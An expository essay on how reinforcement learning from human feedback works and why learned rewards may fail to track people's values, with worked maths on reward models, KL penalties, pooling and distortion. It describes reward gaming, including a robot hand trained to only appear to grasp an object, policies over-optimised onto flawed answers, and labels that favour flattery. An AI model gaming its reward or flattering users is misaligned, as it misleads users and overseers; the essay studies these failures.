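# Limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback for matching human values in deployment

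## How preference training works and what closing the feedback loop means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, now usually a language model, to produce outputs that people judge to be better. People compare samples of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second rates highly. Developers apply RLHF after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Pretraining gives the model a lot of knowledge but no particular tendency to use it to help the person asking. For example, a model that predicts internet text well will often repeat factual errors that are common on the internet.

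Preference training predates chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work from 2011 in which a program inferred its goal from comparisons between behaviours, without a numerical score written by an engineer. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used the idea to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. The method is useful because nobody knows how to write such a score for many tasks, such as summarising a text well. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) describes models that learned to summarise Reddit posts this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to instructions of every kind and called the resulting models InstructGPT. The models in these two papers were far weaker than current ones,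 but the papers document the procedure in more detail than most later work.

### From comparisons to a trained model

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a pretrained model. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these answers. This produced a starting model that would at least attempt the task it was given.

For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked four to nine sampled answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison has the form "answer A is better than answer B" and is called a preference label.

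The developers then fitted a reward model to the labels. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To connect numbers with choices it needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has reward rA and answer B has reward rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

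If the reward model gives two answers equal rewards, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer either one. A gap of 1 raises the predicted chance for the higher-reward answer to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, which is 0.31 if the preferred answer's reward is one point higher than the other's and 1.31 if it is one point lower.

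The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves each probability unchanged. A reward of 5 therefore means nothing by itself, and an answer can score high relative to the alternatives even if all the alternatives are poor. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

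InstructGPT's reward models fit human preferences loosely, as one would expect when raters disagree. Pairs of contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6%.

The last step trains the language model itself, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning, meaning a rule for choosing answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this step, InstructGPT used an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. People give no new feedback at this stage, so training relies on the reward model's scores as a substitute for their judgments.

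The policy does not simply chase reward, however. The training objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the answers the policy gives, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an answer divided by the starting model's probability for it. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only near the kinds of answers it trained on, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI had already found in 2020 that pushing the learned reward too far eventually made summaries worse, a failure that goes by the name of over-optimisation.

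The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy gives each answer the probability

starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answer A one time in ten and answer B the other nine times, and A's reward is one point higher. With β = 1, A's share rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.5 it rises to 45%, and with β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%.

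Under this formula, an answer that the starting model would never give keeps zero probability whatever its reward, so idealised RLHF reweights what the model could already produce. A small β also turns a moderate preference into a near certainty. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answers A and B, and raters choose A 73% of the time. A policy with β = 1 then also chooses A over B 73% of the time, while a policy with β = 0.1 almost always gives A, so the 27% of judgements that favoured B are barely reflected in its answers.

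Nobody computes this solution directly, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. PPO only approaches it, by sampling answers and adjusting.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. A second group of contractors, who had supplied no training labels, had much the same preferences. In the 2020 summarization project, raters had likewise preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to a 12-billion-parameter one trained only by imitation. Those raters tended to like longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries close to the maximum length allowed. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which raters preferred one model's summaries to the human-written ones from 70% to 65%, so length accounted for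 a minority of the gain. The people who had written the prompts or posts were not asked in either project's evaluation whether the output served them.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective in fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy. If the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β) and divides by Z, then the reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of (policy probability / starting probability), plus a term containing Z that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so this term cancels, leaving a formula for the probability of each label in terms of the policy alone. DPO adjusts the policy to make the labels as probable as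 possible. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with simpler implementation and steadier training. But DPO doesn't change what the labels record, so anything a comparison leaves out about a person's interests is missing from its implicit reward, just as it is from an explicit one. Standard DPO works from a fixed batch of comparisons, whereas the policy in classical RLHF keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. KTO, one of the many variants listed in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable, which is closer to a thumbs-up button than to a comparison. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from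 Human Feedback*, observes that people now use "RLHF" loosely for several of these overlapping methods, although strictly it is one member of a family. "Preference training" is a convenient name for the family.

### Open and closed loops

In a feedback loop, someone judges a model's answers, those judgements change the model, and the changed model gives new answers to be judged. Preference training can be done with or without such a loop.

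The cheapest approach is to collect labels once, train the model, and release it. This is an open loop because the developer collects no new labels as the model changes. The standard example is direct preference optimization (DPO) on a public dataset. The weakness of this approach is that training changes the model's answers, and by the end they may be unlike any that raters compared. The reward for those answers, whether explicit or implicit, is then an extrapolation.

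A developer can instead return to the raters during training, show them answers from the latest policy, refit the reward model on the new labels, and train the policy again. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these steps could repeat continuously, though most of their own comparisons came from models at the imitation stage. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes repetition as normal practice, and Kaufmann and colleagues include it in their account of the method, in which a person keeps refining the objective as the system learns. New labels keep the reward model up to date with the policy's current behavior. This closes a feedback loop between the model and its paid raters, which can repeat many times before anyone uses the model.

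The third possibility is a loop that runs through deployment, in which people use a released model for their own purposes. The developer uses their judgements to train the model further and releases the updated version, which they then judge in turn. This is a closed feedback loop in the full sense, and is what closing the loop means for a released model.

Closing the feedback loop takes more than user data. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on OpenAI's website, and OpenAI told those customers that it might train on what they typed. Contractors, rather than the customers, judged the responses, so OpenAI learned what customers asked for but not whether they were satisfied with what they got.

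### Who does the judging

Four kinds of judge can supply a preference label, and they have different things to go on.

| Judge | What the judgement rests on | When it comes |
|---|---|---|
| Rater (a person paid to judge answers for training) | The prompt, the candidate answers and the developer's instructions | Before release, or between releases |
| End user (a person using the model for their own ends) | Their own purpose and circumstances, usually a single answer, and sometimes what came of it | During use or afterwards |
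| AI judge (a model rating answers by a general standard) | The prompt, the answer and often a written set of criteria | At any time, in large quantities |
| Simulated user (a model playing a person) | A description of the person and the conversation so far | At any time, without a real user |

The contractors who rated answers for Ouyang and colleagues could not see how those answers would be used. They had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and the researchers acknowledged that these inferences could be wrong. Early in the project, the contractors also had to mark whether answers were "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They replaced it with narrower questions that raters could answer from the text, such as whether an answer contained violent content.

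End users know what they wanted, while raters have to guess. But people often ask a question because they do not know the answer, which makes them poor judges of whether the reply is correct. End users are also not the only people with a stake. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that builds a product on a language model and wants to maximise the time people spend on it, which is not necessarily what those people want. A model can also affect people who never use it, such as a tenant whose landlord asks it for advice about them. "Human values in deployment" therefore means what all the people affected by a released model care about, in the situations where it is used.

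AI judges and simulated users both use a model in place of a person, but an AI judge applies one standard to everybody, while a simulated user has its own aim within a conversation. Anthropic (2026) uses both in testing. To check Claude Sonnet 5.5 for political even-handedness, the company gave it 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, and another Claude model acted as the AI judge, grading the answers for similar depth and quality. To test Claude Haiku 5.5 on elections, Anthropic had a model play a user who tried over several messages to get it to break the rules. This simulated user followed instructions from the company's policy experts. Both examples are tests, but developers can also use these methods to produce training labels, and AI judges are already widely used for this.

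### What else laboratories train on

When Ouyang and colleagues wrote, developers relied mainly on human preference labels to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, but they now use other kinds of feedback too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, still call RLHF a default ingredient in many training pipelines. They note that it assumes raters recognise good performance and reward models represent the raters' preferences faithfully. They also discuss reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model makes the judgements, guided by a "constitution", a set of principles written by people.

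For mathematics and programming, developers often don't need subjective judgments, because a program can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes this approach and a newer one for open-ended tasks, in which the developer breaks quality down into a rubric of explicit criteria, an AI judge assesses each criterion, and a formula combines the results into one reward. The rubric approach depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

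The companies' documents show the mixture but not the proportions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes post-training (everything after pretraining) as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution and mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. The company's model report for Sonnet 5.5 says that data from users' feedback and bug reports may also be included. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists people's interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to opt-outs, alongside synthetic data and examples made by experienced professionals. It does not separate what users typed from how they rated the replies, so it does not show how far the loop through deployment is closed. OpenAI's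 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to think before answering, and that this helps them follow the company's written policies.

Preference labels are only one component, so a written policy or an automatic check can make up for some of their limits. But a developer can't learn from either one whether an answer suited the person who received it, unless whoever wrote it foresaw that person's situation.

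### Where the method can go wrong

Casper and colleagues surveyed the weaknesses of RLHF in 2023, when it was the main way of preparing chatbots for release. They grouped the problems by stage of the training pipeline, which is still a useful way to divide them. Some problems arise in the human feedback, as when a rater misjudges an answer. Others arise in the reward model, which can learn the wrong thing from accurate labels. The rest arise in the policy, which can behave badly in new situations even if the reward model was right about the old ones. The survey also separates "tractable" problems, which better practice within RLHF could solve, from "fundamental" ones, which would require a method other than RLHF, though it acknowledges that this distinction is not sharp.

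Casper and colleagues count raters' lack of information among the tractable problems. In their example, a robot hand was trained from human feedback to grasp an object, but the raters watched it on a flat screen. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. A second camera angle might well have fixed this. For a chatbot's answer, the missing information includes what the person does next and how it turns out, which hasn't happened yet when a rater reads the transcript before release. Developers can collect this information once the chatbot has real users, but Casper and colleagues warn that labels taken freely from a product's users can be biased, or even planted by someone who wants to corrupt the model.

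There are three questions to answer. How far can preference training make a released model serve the values of the people it affects? Can AI judges, simulated users or simulated outcomes replace human judgement from real use? When is feeding that judgement back into training impossible or unwise?

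## What a preference label can and cannot say about values

A preference label records that someone judged one answer better than another. Preference training can serve people's values only as far as a developer can infer those values from these labels. Even a complete record of one person's choices is compatible with very different values. Pooling many people's choices loses further information, including how much each person cares.

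### Six things a model might be aligned to

Researchers use the phrase "aligning AI with human values" for several different aims. Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six of them in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. These aims can call for different responses in a case like the following. A woman wants to open a café with her savings and a bank loan, and she asks a chatbot to review her business plan before she sends it to the bank. The plan is weak because it assumes twice as many customers as the room can seat. The chatbot writes two reviews, one that praises the plan and one that points out the problem, and she prefers the praise.

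| Target | What an aligned model does | Which review it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the words of the request ask for | Either, since both are reviews |
| Intentions | What she meant by the request | The critical one, if she wanted to find problems before the bank does |
| Expressed preferences | What her choices show that she prefers | The flattering one |
| Preferences on reflection | What she would want if she were informed and rational | The critical one, though she might still decide to open the café |
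| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | The critical one, perhaps with advice to keep her savings |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her standards or society's | The critical one, and no help with hiding the problem from the bank |

Only her expressed preferences clearly favour the flattering review, and her label would record these. Gabriel calls them "revealed preferences" and sees practical advantages in them because the data are accessible and economists have long studied them. But people sometimes prefer things that harm them, and some of their preferences are to restrict or hurt others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little. And choices are not reliable evidence of what people prefer in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies.

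The other targets also have problems. A model that follows a badly worded instruction too literally can produce a result the user didn't want. To work out what the woman would want on reflection, somebody has to decide which of her errors to correct, and even a fully informed person can want to harm herself or others. Her interests can't settle the matter either, because deceiving the bank might serve them. Gabriel favours moral principles that leave people free to direct an AI system within limits. This leaves open which principles to use and who chooses them.

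The café case is unusual. If someone asks for a French translation and prefers the more accurate one, their label fits all six targets. Labels are a good guide when the targets agree, as they probably do for most everyday requests. The problem lies in requests where the targets disagree.

If a paid rater compares the two reviews instead, the label records an opinion about which answer better meets some criterion, such as helpfulness, rather than a preference about the rater's own life. That can be an advantage, since a rater told to penalise flattery would choose the critical review. But the criterion is often vague. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, criticise an influential Anthropic project from 2022 for mostly letting its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Two raters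 can then disagree because they value different things or because they read the question differently, and their labels don't show which.

### Why labels alone cannot settle one person's values

Suppose a developer wants to get from the woman's choices to what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that choices alone can never be enough. Their paper is about inferring a person's goals from behaviour in general, but giving a label is a kind of behaviour, so the argument carries over:

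1. A label results from what a person values together with how that person gets from values to choices, including any errors of judgement.
2. The developer observes the label and neither of its two causes.
3. Any set of labels fits many different combinations of values and errors.
4. Combinations that fit the labels equally well can favour opposite answers.
5. Therefore labels alone cannot settle which answer serves the person's values.

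The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is less obvious but has a short proof. Any set of values fits the observed choices perfectly when combined with a way of choosing that produces those choices whatever the person values.

Less contrived combinations also fit. Suppose the woman would choose the flattering review 73% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, its reward is then 1 point higher than that of the critical review. Now suppose her chance of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−k × gap)), where the gap is how much more she values the flattering review than the critical one, and k measures how reliably she acts on her values. A gap of 1 with k = 1 gives 73%, and so does a gap of 2 with k = 0.5. A gap of −1 with k = −1 also gives 73%, but it describes someone who values the critical review more and systematically picks the wrong one. More realistically, she may value the critical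 review by 1 point more, while praise adds 2 points to how good a review looks to her. The flattering review then looks 1 point better, which again gives 73% with k = 1.

The fourth premise follows from the same example. She may value reassurance and have judged correctly, in which case the flattering review serves her, or she may value accuracy and have mistaken the praise for an accurate assessment, in which case the critical review does. Asking her to compare a thousand more pairs of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same answers.

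Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that we can't infer a person's values by choosing the simplest explanation of her behavior, which is how scientists usually choose between rival theories that fit the same data. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given a record of her choices, a program needs almost nothing more to express the explanation that she values doing exactly what she did and does it perfectly. A realistic explanation needs much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways her when she prices wine, and why it sways her more for chocolate. Reversing both her values and her way of choosing also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so we can't even use simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

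There is a proof that absurd explanations are among the simplest, provided that the programming language is a reasonable one. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture, which the paper supports mostly with qualitative arguments. The conjecture is plausible, and the weaker conclusion in step 5 doesn't depend on it.

The best reply is that nobody starts from labels alone. People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. For example, hardly anyone concludes that a person who loses at chess wanted to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. They hope that a learning system given a few such assumptions could infer the rest from data.

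*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a general assumption of this kind, called resource rationality, under which people choose sensibly given their limited time, attention and mental computing power. Mistakes then follow a pattern, and choices made after longer thought deserve more weight. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to put into practice.

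In the café case, the developer could show the woman the two reviews again with the seating problem marked. If she switches to the critical review, it becomes more likely that she values accuracy and had misjudged the praise. This inference assumes that pointing out the problem improved her judgement instead of changing what she wanted. That is easy to accept for seating capacity, but for a question about religion or how to raise a child, people would disagree about which of her judgements was better.

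Asking people whether an inferred description of their values is right may not be a reliable check. In Fell (2026), *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, twelve people in the UK helped build AI agents to represent their preferences about home energy, and most came to feel that their agent represented them well. But when the people and their agents separately answered the same questions about five new scenarios, their answers matched only some of the time. The sample is small, but the result shows that someone can approve of a description that predicts their choices poorly.

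The identification argument therefore doesn't rule out learning values from labels combined with assumptions about human error. But those assumptions can't be learned from the labels, and standard preference training makes a crude one, that errors are random noise around what the person values. Favoring flattery is a systematic error, so this assumption doesn't account for it.

### How pooled labels lose intensity

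Even if everyone judged perfectly and we knew it, pooling their labels would still cause problems, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them.

Say that a prompt has two possible answers and that we can measure how much each person values each one, from 0 to 1:

| Group | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
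| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

Answer B is worth almost twice as much as answer A on average, but A wins 60% of the votes if everyone votes for the answer they value more. The votes don't record that the larger group barely cares which answer it gets, while the smaller group cares a great deal.

A reward model fitted to these votes would score A 0.41 points higher than B, because that gap predicts a 60% share for A. Training then magnifies the difference. If the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time. People in the smaller group would almost always get an answer that is worthless to them.

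The result improves if people make random errors. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with these values as the rewards. Members of the larger group then pick A only 52% of the time, because the two answers are nearly equal for them, while members of the smaller group pick B 73% of the time. Overall, B wins about 58% of comparisons, which is the right result. The errors help because people make fewer of them when the difference between the answers matters more to them, so the error rate reflects how strong their preferences are.

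How well this works depends on how consistently people choose the option they value more. Let a person's chance of choosing A be 1 / (1 + exp(−s × difference in value)), where a higher s means more consistent choices. The calculation above used s = 1. B keeps its majority until s reaches about 16, when members of the larger group choose A five times out of six despite the tiny difference in value. Above that point A wins, so more consistent raters would make the pooled result worse in this example.

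One person's labels also don't record how strongly that person prefers one answer to another. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers a choice between two models, one of which does better on a critical medical question where an invented fact could be dangerous. A win on that question counts the same as a win on any other. The paper proves that no training method that relies only on which answer won can always select the best available model, because such data don't show how to weigh a better answer on one prompt against a worse answer on another.

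### What reward models compute when people disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) work out what a standard reward model learns from mixed labels. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following.

A reward model trained on preference labels provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure taken from a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that labelers prefer it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited labels, comparisons drawn evenly from all pairs of answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

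The Borda count is the same as majority rule when there are two answers, but with more it depends on which other answers are in the comparison. If the example also includes an answer C, which the larger group values at 0.1 and the smaller group at 0.5, everyone prefers B to C. If people vote without error, A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model now ranks B above A, although nobody has changed their mind about either. In this case, adding C favours the answer with the higher average value, but adding a different answer could favour the one with the lower average value.

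Disagreement doesn't always cause problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer (with a mild condition on its shape). This assumption might be roughly true of raters who differ haphazardly about which summary reads better, but it fails when disagreement concentrates on particular answers. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. That is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the grant to afford college. The researchers prove that in general no deterministic method can recover even the order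 of average values from people's comparisons of answers, however many there are.

The college example is hypothetical, but the paper also tests real labels. The researchers used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on responses to "jailbreaks", prompts that try to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. The labels did not indicate which criterion the rater had used, so the combined model blended the two.

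The paper's remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range signals that people disagree or that criteria conflict. Judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the rate of preferring harmful responses to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment tested reward models and did not train a chatbot with them, but it shows that a developer can detect some hidden context without having recorded it.

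### How much value pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much value a training method can lose. They define a method's distortion as the average value the best possible policy would deliver divided by the average value the trained policy delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means no value is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people might get only half the value they could have had.

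Their model makes several assumptions. Each person's values lie between 0 and 1 on a scale that is comparable between people, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness s. The number of labels is unlimited, and the analysis treats one prompt at a time. If each person gives just one comparison, then no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

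This is 1.08 for s = 1 and 2.53 for s = 5. At s = 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

The proof builds a population whose labels contain no usable information. In an example with s = 5, a fifth of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group picks the special answer 99.3% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and a tiny change in the group sizes makes it exactly half. Comparisons between any two of the other answers are also split evenly. The special answer is worth 0.20 on average and the others 0.08, but nothing in the labels shows which answer is special. Collecting several comparisons from each person could in principle help, since the same people would keep choosing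 the same answer, but the usual methods don't use this pattern.

RLHF does worse than this unavoidable minimum. Gölz and colleagues prove that if training can move the policy any distance from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about s when s is large, which is twice the minimum. If that distance is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially with s. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their theoretical model.

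The exponential result depends on which answers people compare. Take s = 5 again and three answers, X, Y and Z. Suppose that 97% of people value X at 0.2, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while the other 3% value only Y, at 1. X is worth 0.19 on average and Y only 0.03, and people choose X over Y 71% of the time. But suppose that for every comparison of X with Y, the labels contain well over a hundred of X with Z and well over a hundred of Y with Z. The rewards of X and Y then depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z. X beats Z 3.2% of the time and Y beats it 3.6% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer Y, so Y gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces Z, and the limit on its movement keeps Z rare, training leads the model to produce Y instead of X, and people get less than a sixth of the value they could have had.

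An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback avoids this failure. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of fitting a reward to each answer. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the minimum distortion in all the settings they study.

All these figures are worst cases, so they don't measure how much value real systems lose. A guarantee about the average can also hide large losses for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person, trained policies on the comparisons, and measured how well each policy served six overlapping groups, such as people with children, using ratings from people held out of training. For the worst-served group,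 Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, which is worse than the 1.12 from picking a coffee at random. A method that takes people's group memberships into account and can serve them different coffees achieved 1.08.

This suggests that part of the problem is trying to give everyone the same thing. But Brodkey and colleagues show that grouping users doesn't improve the worst-case limit if the information used to group them is unrelated to what they value. Training on individual users' feedback goes further than grouping, and experiments such as PRISM-X have tried it with real people.

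One could also question whether average value is the right standard. It requires comparing one person's 0.6 with another person's 1, which some economists and philosophers reject. It also gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to them could be dangerous. Majority voting at least counts everyone equally. I don't mean to suggest

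 that this settles the matter, since a majority that barely cares can then outvote a minority with a great deal to lose, as in the Pell Grant case. Whichever standard a developer prefers, choosing one is a moral decision, and fitting a single reward model to everyone's labels makes that decision by default.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The results so far are based on the assumptions that people's values fit on a numerical scale and that a good model satisfies their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both assumptions, which they consider part of a "preferentist" approach to AI alignment.

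They first argue that preferences are conclusions people reach from their reasons and values. The label from the café case shows that the woman preferred one review, but not whether she wanted encouragement, liked the writing or believed the praise. Her reason affects what she would want from a review of her tax return. A reward model that has learned only the conclusion may therefore generalise badly to new kinds of request.

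They also argue that some values have no common scale. Suppose someone must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say that either option is better. That is different from finding them equally good, because a small bonus would break a tie, but an extra hundred dollars would hardly settle this choice. A reward model cannot represent the difference because it gives each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

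*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines this point about plural values with two others: that facts about what people chose don't establish what anyone ought to do, and that a fixed description of values will stop fitting as AI changes the world. For example, "transparency" might once have meant giving a clear explanation. Once a model can write clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, the word could mean either clarity or accuracy about the model's reasoning, and old labels don't distinguish the two. Spizzirri argues that, for any method that stops updating its target, known solutions to each of these three problems run into the other two.

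This is a better argument for continuing to collect feedback than for giving up on preferences. Spizzirri claims that retraining on new labels would not help, because people would express them in the old vocabulary. But people's concepts change too. A rater who has learned that a model's explanations can be unfaithful can start to penalise unfaithful ones. The point about plural values applies beyond preference training, since any adviser, human or artificial, eventually has to give one answer, but a reward model also hides the trade-off between those values.

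Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow norms that suit their social role, such as the norms for a good assistant, and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. This gives a plausible answer in the café case, since a good adviser would mention the seating. They still consider it reasonable to learn a reward for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where they think people can usually weigh their values against each other.

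The defence of preferences is that there is no better evidence. Nobody can observe values directly, and any alternative to preferences has to be usable. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) requires that people can understand the values, that the values are clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and that different people's values can be reconciled. Norms for a good assistant have to meet the same requirements. To find out what those norms are, or whether an answer meets them, a developer has to ask people, whose judgements can be mistaken and have to be combined. There is also a worry about paternalism, because a developer who overrides the woman's choice in favour of what is good for her needs some authority to do so, whereas her own choice at least came from her.

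I think

 this one is better: a label amounts to little more than that, and as evidence it is worth having. The trouble comes from treating it as the goal. A doctor relies on what patients report about their pain, but a treatment that only changed the reports would be a failure. Preference training has no such safeguard of its own, because its objective rewards whatever answer the reward model predicts people will prefer. A written policy against flattery can supply one of the missing assumptions, that people who ask for a review want a true one, and labels can then guide what the policy leaves open, such as how gently to break the news about the seating.

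## Why a reward learned in training can fail in use

A trained model could still serve people badly even if its developer had settled whose preferences to count and how to combine them, and every label recorded the right judgement. This is because the policy learns from a reward model that has been fitted to only a tiny sample of the answers people might receive.

One reason a learned reward can fail in use is that people send a released model prompts unlike those in the labelled data, and a rule that the reward model learned from the old prompts may fail on the new ones. For example, if most labelled prompts ask for emails and summaries, the reward model may learn that a confident tone goes with quality. That rule is risky for questions about drug doses. This failure can occur even if training barely changes the policy.

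The other reason is over-optimisation, which can happen even if the prompts stay the same. Training raises the probability of whatever scores highly, including answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Lambert's *Over Optimization* contrasts this with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy gets better at earning the learned reward, even on fresh prompts, but that reward no longer matches what people wanted.

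Over-optimisation and a change in prompts between training and use need different remedies. The KL penalty can restrain over-optimisation because it limits how far the answers to a given prompt can change, but it does not affect which prompts people send.

### One flawed answer in a thousand

Suppose the starting model gives a flawed answer to a prompt one time in a thousand, such as one that cites a medical study that doesn't exist. The other answers are all equally good, and the reward model correctly gives them the same score, which we set at 0. It scores the flawed answer 2, perhaps because answers with citations usually did well in the labelled data. The flawed answer's true reward on the same scale is −2.

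A reward model that is wrong about only one in a thousand of the starting model's answers can still lead the trained model to give a flawed answer almost every time. Suppose the starting model gives a flawed answer with probability 0.001, and the reward model assigns it a reward of 2 and every other answer a reward of 0. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.2, the flawed answer's multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,026, so its weight is 0.001 × 22,026, or about 22.03. The other answers have a combined weight of 0.999. The flawed answer's share after training is therefore 22.03 / 23.03, or about 96%.

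The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of the flawed answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.99% |

The KL penalty is working as designed here. At β = 0.2, the policy has moved a KL distance of 6.4, which gives a penalty of 0.2 × 6.4 ≈ 1.29. The average learned reward has risen by 1.91, which is more than the penalty, so the objective has increased even though the average true reward has fallen from about 0 to −1.91.

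A standard test of the reward model would probably not reveal the problem. If the developer draws pairs of answers from the starting model, only about one pair in 500 includes the flawed answer, so the mistake lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Nobody would notice such a small change in reward models that are around 72% accurate, as InstructGPT's were. A contractor who ranked nine answers to this prompt would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing the flawed one.

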